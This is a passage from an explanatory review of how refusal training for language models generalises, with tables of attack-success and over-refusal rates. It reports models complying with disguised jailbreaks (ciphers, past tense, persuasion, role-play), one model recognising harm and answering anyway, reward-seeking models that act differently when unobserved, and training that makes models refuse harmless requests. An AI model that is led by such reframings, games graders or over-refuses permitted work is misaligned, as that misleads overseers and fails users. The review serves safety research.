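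Keeping the prompts private reduces this risk. Gray Swan does so for all its benchmarks, and Scale AI adds a private set to its FORTRESS ranking. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private test sets more weight in its index of general ability, to stop developers from gaming it. But outsiders can't check private prompts for mistakes, such as mistranslations or harmless requests labelled as harmful.

Private prompts can still miss the same harms as the safety data if both come from similar lists of harms. NVIDIA and its partners released a list of risks from open models, along with tests for them. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) reports that some of these risks had no public test, so the company wrote new tests. Starting from a list of risks rather than existing tests revealed which tests were missing.

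Shared blind spots also make it hard to estimate how many gaps remain. Suppose one team finds 40 gaps in a model and another finds 30, with 10 in common. The method ecologists use to estimate animal populations from repeated captures would give a total of 40 × 30 / 10 = 120 gaps. This assumes that the teams search independently. If both work from the same list of harms, they might have 20 gaps in common, and the estimate would fall to 60 even though the model is no safer.

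Finally, any overall refusal rate depends on which requests testers include and how they weight them. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests on nine topics and 50% on a tenth. If all topics count equally, its refusal rate is 94.1%. If topics count according to how often people ask about them, and the tenth makes up one in 1,000 harmful requests, the rate is just under 99%. If topics count according to the damage an answer could do, the rate might be close to 50%. Testers have no agreed way to choose between these weightings or to list all the topics.

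## Can different training close the gaps?

Different training can close many of the known gaps, and some of the improvement carries over to requests unlike those in the training data. But no method tested so far stops every unfamiliar attack, and the methods that reduce harmful answers the most have often made models refuse more harmless requests.

Some repairs target a gap that developers already know about, such as adding past-tense refusals, training in more languages or pairing harmful prompts with harmless ones. Broader methods are meant to help with requests that nobody anticipated. They change different parts of the training:

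| Method | What changes | What training rewards when someone asks for fake reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Varied examples | the choice of prompts | refusing many differently worded requests of this kind |
| Consistency training | the target answer for disguised prompts | giving a disguised request the same answer as the plain one |
| Policy reasoning | the text before the answer | working out which rule applies, then answering |
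| Safe-completion training | how answers earn reward | helping as much as possible without writing usable fakes |
| Reasons and character | the subject of the training text | acting on general reasons against deceiving people |

### More varied examples

WildJailbreak, the dataset used for much of the refusal training in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, was an early attempt to make such training more varied. In *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) collected tactics that real users had tried on chatbots and had language models combine them into new adversarial prompts. To see what each part of the dataset contributed, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instruction data without refusals, plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The full version added 50,000 prompts of each of four types: plain harmful, plain harmless, adversarial harmful and adversarial harmless.

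The first three columns of figures give attack success rates, and the last gives refusals of harmless prompts. The Do-Anything-Now templates come from a different project.

| Safety data added | Plain requests (HarmBench) | Adversarial prompts (WildJailbreak) | Do-Anything-Now templates | Harmless adversarial prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
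| Adversarial only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

Training on plain examples did little against adversarial prompts, but training on adversarial examples helped considerably with plain ones. The harmless examples also seem to have improved refusals of the unfamiliar templates, since attacks succeeded 36.7% of the time without these examples and 14.0% with them. The contrast between harmful and harmless examples may have helped in the same way as Xue and colleagues' matched examples, although the full mix may also have had more examples in total. The templates weren't entirely new, because WildJailbreak's tactics came from the same kind of real-world attacks.

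More safety data doesn't help if the answers are poor. When Jiang and colleagues added older public safety datasets instead, attacks on the plain requests succeeded 66.0% of the time, slightly more than with no safety data. Those datasets were built for comparing pairs of answers, and the better answer in a pair can still be a bad one to imitate.

In a smaller experiment with 150,000 general examples, 2,000 WildJailbreak examples with good answers made the model much safer, but it took up to 60,000 for the model to respond correctly to more than 95% of the test prompts.

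Later researchers tried to get more out of fewer examples by choosing them carefully. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 general examples mixed with between 50 and 1,000 safety examples. They compared safety examples chosen at random with examples balanced across categories of harm. A third set was also balanced but contained only refusals of harmful requests, leaving out examples such as safe answers that didn't refuse. The table gives attack success rates on a separate benchmark.

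| Safety examples | Random | Balanced | Balanced, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 49.5% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 23.4% | 20.4% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.3% |

Balancing the categories lowered the rate by at most 4 percentage points, whereas going from 150 to 500 random examples lowered it by almost 19.

Another option is to use the model's own activations to measure how varied the training prompts are. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, collected 1,494 adversarial prompts from 32 papers and found that attacks with very different wording often produced similar activations in a Mistral model. They therefore picked training prompts one at a time, always taking the prompt whose activation was furthest from the activations of those already chosen.

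After training on 100 prompts chosen this way, the model refused 498 of 2,000 WildJailbreak test prompts, compared with 461 after training on 100 random prompts. The method beat random choice in all 12 comparisons, across two test sets and with 50 to 100 training prompts, but never by more than 37 prompts in 2,000. Chance could explain any one of these differences. Doubling the random prompts from 50 to 100 had a far larger effect, raising refusals from 125 to 461.

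Developers can also train on the prompts that a model handles worst. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) had Llama 3 8B Instruct answer each of 5,000 adversarial prompts 64 times. They kept the 2,388 prompts that got both harmful and safe answers, ranked them by how often the answer was harmful, and trained the model on the hardest half, using its own safe answers as targets. For comparison, they trained some versions on a random half and others on a mix in which half the prompts were harmless adversarial prompts.

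The table shows results on WildJailbreak's test prompts. To calculate d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, I counted every answer to a harmful prompt as a refusal unless the judges called the answer harmful.

| Training | Attack success | Harmless adversarial prompts refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 2.0 |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.0 |
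| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 1.1 |
| Hardest half, plus harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 1.7 |
| Random half, plus harmless prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% | 1.9 |

None of the trained versions was better than the original at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. They mostly became more likely to refuse anything that looked like an attack. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B model showed the same pattern, and even its better mixed version refused 52.4% of the harmless prompts. Training on hard examples is therefore an efficient way to reduce harmful answers, but in this experiment it didn't make refusals more selective.

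### The same answer to both wordings

Consistency training uses the fact that a model often refuses a plain request but answers a disguised version. Developers record the model's refusal of the plain request, then train it to give the same refusal to the disguised one:

loss = −log p(refusal of the plain request | disguised request)

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues applied this to Google's Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They disguised HarmBench requests in several ways and kept only the cases where the model refused the plain version but answered the disguised one. This left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

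They also tested a version that works on activations instead of answers. It makes the activations for the disguised prompt match those that the original model had for the plain prompt:

loss = average of |h(disguised) − h₀(plain)|²

The average covers all layers and the final tokens that both prompts share. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, including those from DPO with the refusal as the chosen answer and from ordinary fine-tuning on refusals written by the older Gemini 2.0 Flash.

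| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildGuard test | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Consistent answers | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Consistent activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Older model's refusals | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

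Training for consistent answers stopped most of the attacks, some of which used disguises that were not in the training data. But the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts the model refused rose from 2% to 27%. The harmless tests were small, with 86 and 105 prompts, but a 25-point increase is too large to be noise. Irpan and colleagues trained without any harmless examples and expect that adding some would make the model refuse fewer harmless prompts.

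Whether the model became more selective depends on the test. Averaged over the two harmful and two harmless sets, d′ rose from about 1.3 to 2.3, but on the WildGuard and WildJailbreak prompts alone, it fell from 2.1 to 2.0.

Because the target answers come from the current model, developers don't have to rewrite old examples when their policy changes. But the method can only spread behaviour the model already has. If a model writes fake reviews when asked plainly, there is no refusal to copy, and training on its answers would make it write them consistently. So consistency training is better suited to gaps caused by wording than to gaps in the topics a model refuses.

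Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed how the model learns from the plain request. Instead of copying a fixed refusal, the model writes its own answer to the disguised request at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model sees only the plain request and rates each token of that answer. Training reduces the average of

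log p(token | disguised request) − log p₀(token | plain request)

Suppose the model starts its answer to a disguised request with "Sure" half the time. If the frozen copy gives "Sure" a probability of only 1% after the plain request, the difference in log probability is 3.9, and training makes the model less likely to start with "Sure". If both models instead give "Sorry" a probability of 90%, the difference is zero.

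The researchers trained two Qwen 3 models and GPT-OSS-20B on 100 HarmBench requests and tested them on 100 others. Before training, disguised requests succeeded 32% to 38% of the time. After training, they succeeded at most 1% of the time with the new method and at most 4% with fixed refusals. The difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

A tougher test used attacking models, each trained with reinforcement learning against one defended model. The attackers succeeded on 97% of requests against the models before the new training, and on about 1% or fewer after it. It is unclear how much better this is than training on fixed refusals, because the paper's figures conflict. The results section reports attack success rates of 12% and 4% against the two Qwen models trained on fixed refusals. The abstract says that such models resisted 87% of attacks on average, but the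 introduction says that the attackers succeeded on 87% of requests.

The fixed-refusal training may also have been badly tuned. It cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy to below 10% on tests of science, maths and instruction-following, whereas the Gemma 3 models that Irpan and colleagues trained in a similar way kept their scores on a general knowledge test.

In another experiment, Han and colleagues tested whether the training carried over to areas of safety it hadn't covered. During training, they gave the frozen copy a safety fact, for example that toddlers can choke on whole cherry tomatoes, while the model in training received only a parent's request for a snack recipe. For two of three models, the new method produced more relevant warnings than training on fixed answers did, and for the third the two methods performed equally well. This suggests that training can teach a model to use knowledge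 it already has, including on topics missing from its training examples. However, one Llama model became more likely to refuse harmless questions.

### Reasoning about a policy first

A reasoning model can write out which rule applies before it answers. OpenAI taught o1 and o3 to do this with a method called deliberative alignment. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, a model receives a request and the relevant written policy, then produces its reasoning and an answer. Developers then remove the policy from the prompt and train the model on the rest, so it learns to recall the policy by itself.

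*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a small public dataset of this kind. The researchers started with about 41,000 harmful requests from 18 sources, wrote a policy for each of eight categories, and had DeepSeek R1 reason about the policy relevant to each request. GPT-4o graded the results, and only 2,368 examples got full marks for safety, use of the policy and quality of reasoning. The researchers selected 1,000 of these, balanced across categories and sources.

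An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, previously trained to imitate R1, was fine-tuned on these examples for five epochs. Its average safety score rose from 55.7 to 94.6, and its score on adversarial WildJailbreak prompts rose from 53.2 to 92.8. Its average on reasoning tests fell by only about one point. But all 1,000 training requests are harmful, and these safety tests include no harmless requests that look harmful, so we can't tell from the scores whether the model became too ready to refuse.

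Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, compared reasoning-based training with plain refusal training. Both versions started from Llama 3.1 base models and used the same 5,000 harmful and 30,000 helpful requests. In the reasoning version, GPT-4o wrote answers that followed guidelines on how to think through a request, check the reasoning for harm and base the final answer on that check. The table gives attack success rates. All rows except the first cover types of attack that were absent from training.

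| Type of request | 8B, plain refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, plain refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Jailbreak templates | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Cipher | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |
| Automated rewriting | 96% | 68% | 94% | 58% |

Reasoning helped against every unfamiliar attack, but persuasion and automated rewriting still worked very often. The researchers noticed that the rewritten prompts often relied on invented roles, so they added a guideline about such roles to the prompt. The attack's success rate against the 70B model then fell from 58% to 4%. A written rule can quickly fix a known problem, but this result is little evidence of how the model would handle the next attack, because the researchers wrote the rule after seeing this one succeed.

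Training on more plain refusals worked poorly compared with training on reasoning. When Wang, Qin and colleagues increased the harmful examples for the 8B model from 800 to 5,000, attacks using past-tense questions succeeded less often, but those using templates, ciphers and persuasion succeeded more often. The helpful examples increased even more, from 2,500 to 30,000, which may have made the model more likely to answer.

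Training on step-by-step reasoning alone hardly helped either. In a test with the smaller dataset, templates succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 31.5% after training on plain refusals. In one example, the model noted that a request was harmful and then answered it anyway, another case in which recognising harm and refusing are separate steps. Adding a written check for harm lowered the templates' success rate to 11%, and requiring the final answer to follow from that check lowered it to 4.5%.

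The researchers argue that plainly trained models already know enough to refuse unfamiliar attacks, because sampling many answers usually produced at least one that was safe. The share of past-tense questions to which the 8B model gave no safe answer fell from 50% with one try to 20% with 64. But a model that refuses a prompt 5% of the time has a 96% chance of refusing at least once in 64 tries, so one safe answer among 64 is weak evidence of reliable knowledge.

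Reasoning training isn't always the most effective defence. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, persuasion attacks succeeded 26% of the time after reasoning training, compared with 2% and 4% after two methods that train the model's activations directly. The main tests of helpfulness covered coding, maths and tool use, so they don't measure whether any of these methods made the model refuse more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

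### Scoring the harm in the answer

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, bases the model's response on how much harm the answer could do rather than on whether the prompt deserves a refusal. Yuan and colleagues illustrate why this matters with OpenAI's o3, which refused a bluntly worded request for technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. It gave them in full when the request sounded like an engineering problem, although the information was equally usable in both cases.

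During reinforcement learning, one grader scores an answer's safety from 0 to 1 and another scores its helpfulness from 0 to 1. The reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

An honest explanation of why the model can't help, or a useful alternative, also counts as helpful. Suppose a user asks how sellers of fake reviews avoid getting caught. These scores are invented:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
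|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed working methods | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Flat refusal | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Overview of how websites detect fakes | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| The same overview with one usable trick | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The general overview scores higher than both the refusal and the detailed methods, as intended. The last row shows a weakness of multiplying the scores, since a slightly unsafe answer can score highest if it is helpful enough. How often this happens depends on how severely the safety grader penalizes small violations.

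OpenAI also had to rewrite its policy. Models were previously supposed to refuse requests for advice or instructions on wrongdoing. The test is now whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so a model may describe common car-theft tactics in general terms but not explain how to carry them out. If the user states an intention to cause harm, the model should still refuse.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, sampling four answers to each. They compared o3 with GPT-5, and also compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. In the second comparison, which better isolates the effect of that training, safe-completion training made answers safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, while safety on clearly malicious requests stayed about the same. The remaining unsafe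 answers were less severe, and the safe ones were more helpful.

Judging the answer should help with disguised requests, because a working set of instructions is harmful however the user asks for it. This fits evidence from *Any-Depth Alignment* that harmful text becomes easier to detect inside a model as the answer gets longer. But a test on real ChatGPT traffic measures performance on the requests people currently send, and doesn't separately measure performance on topics or attacks missing from training.

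### Teaching reasons and character

Another approach is to train a model on why certain behaviour is wrong and hope that it applies the reasons elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested this on older Claude models in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*. In one experiment, they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This almost eliminated its misbehaviour in a test where the model itself faced fictional dilemmas, even though advising someone is quite different from facing the choice. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic explains how the model should act and why.

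Training on cases that closely resembled the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits of the model's behaviour. Here, examples that were less similar to the test but had good reasons generalised better than close ones. This is hard to explain with a density hypothesis based on prompt similarity. However, the experiments measured a model's own conduct, not how often it refuses harmful requests from users.

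OpenAI had less success with a related idea. It added documents about alignment to midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The model behaved better in chat but not on agent tasks. Researchers have found the same divide in ordinary refusals.

In a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He added that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of situations. This is a general judgement rather than a measured rate, so it doesn't contradict the successes in *Teaching Claude Why*, but it suggests they are not yet typical.

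### Variety can favour unwanted strategies too

A model trained on many kinds of task may learn general strategies instead of tricks for particular tasks. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework published by van der Weij and colleagues in December 2026, predicts this for reinforcement learning with a fixed amount of computing power.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose training rewards a model 1,000 times, spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn 100 rewards, while a strategy that works on all of them can earn 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, the trick can earn only ten, while the general strategy can still earn 1,000. The general strategy's advantage grows from tenfold to a hundredfold.

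Training on varied tasks might strengthen a model's tendency to refuse to help people harm others, because that strategy could work across many tasks. But working out what the grader wants and providing it also works across tasks, and van der Weij and colleagues predict that variety favours this kind of reward-seeking too. A model that refuses for this reason could score well in every safety test and behave differently where it expects no grader, so good results on varied tests can't by themselves show which general strategy a model has learned. The framework doesn't show that refusal training has produced such a model.

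### Could training ever remove every harmful answer?

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, argue that under certain assumptions, some way around a model's refusals will always remain. They treat a prompt as a harmful subject plus the wording around it. They assume that the pretraining data contained harmful text about the subject, that the model learned to reproduce it, and that an attacker can change the wording to shift the model's output probabilities by some distance. Unless alignment has moved nearly all of the model's behaviour further than that distance from the region of harmful outputs, an attacker has some minimum chance of finding wording that works.

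The formula for preference training shows more simply why harmful answers can remain possible. Training maximises the reward minus β times the drift from the starting model. If it does so perfectly, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

p₀(answer) × exp(r(answer) / β)

The exponential is never zero. An answer that was possible before training therefore stays possible, however low its finite reward.

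The harmful answer can become extremely unlikely, though. Suppose a model initially gives a harmful answer 10% of the time and refuses 90% of the time, and the refusal's reward is higher by 10. With β at 1, perfect training would reduce the harmful answer's probability to about 1 in 200,000. With β at 0.5, it would be about 1 in 4 billion. At temperature zero, the model would refuse every time in both cases.

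Neither argument determines how large the remaining probability must be for a real model. The result of Su, Kempe and Ullrich depends on how far an attacker can shift the model's behaviour and how thoroughly training has moved it away from harm, and better training could change both. The rates that Angell and colleagues measured by repeated sampling already differ greatly between models.
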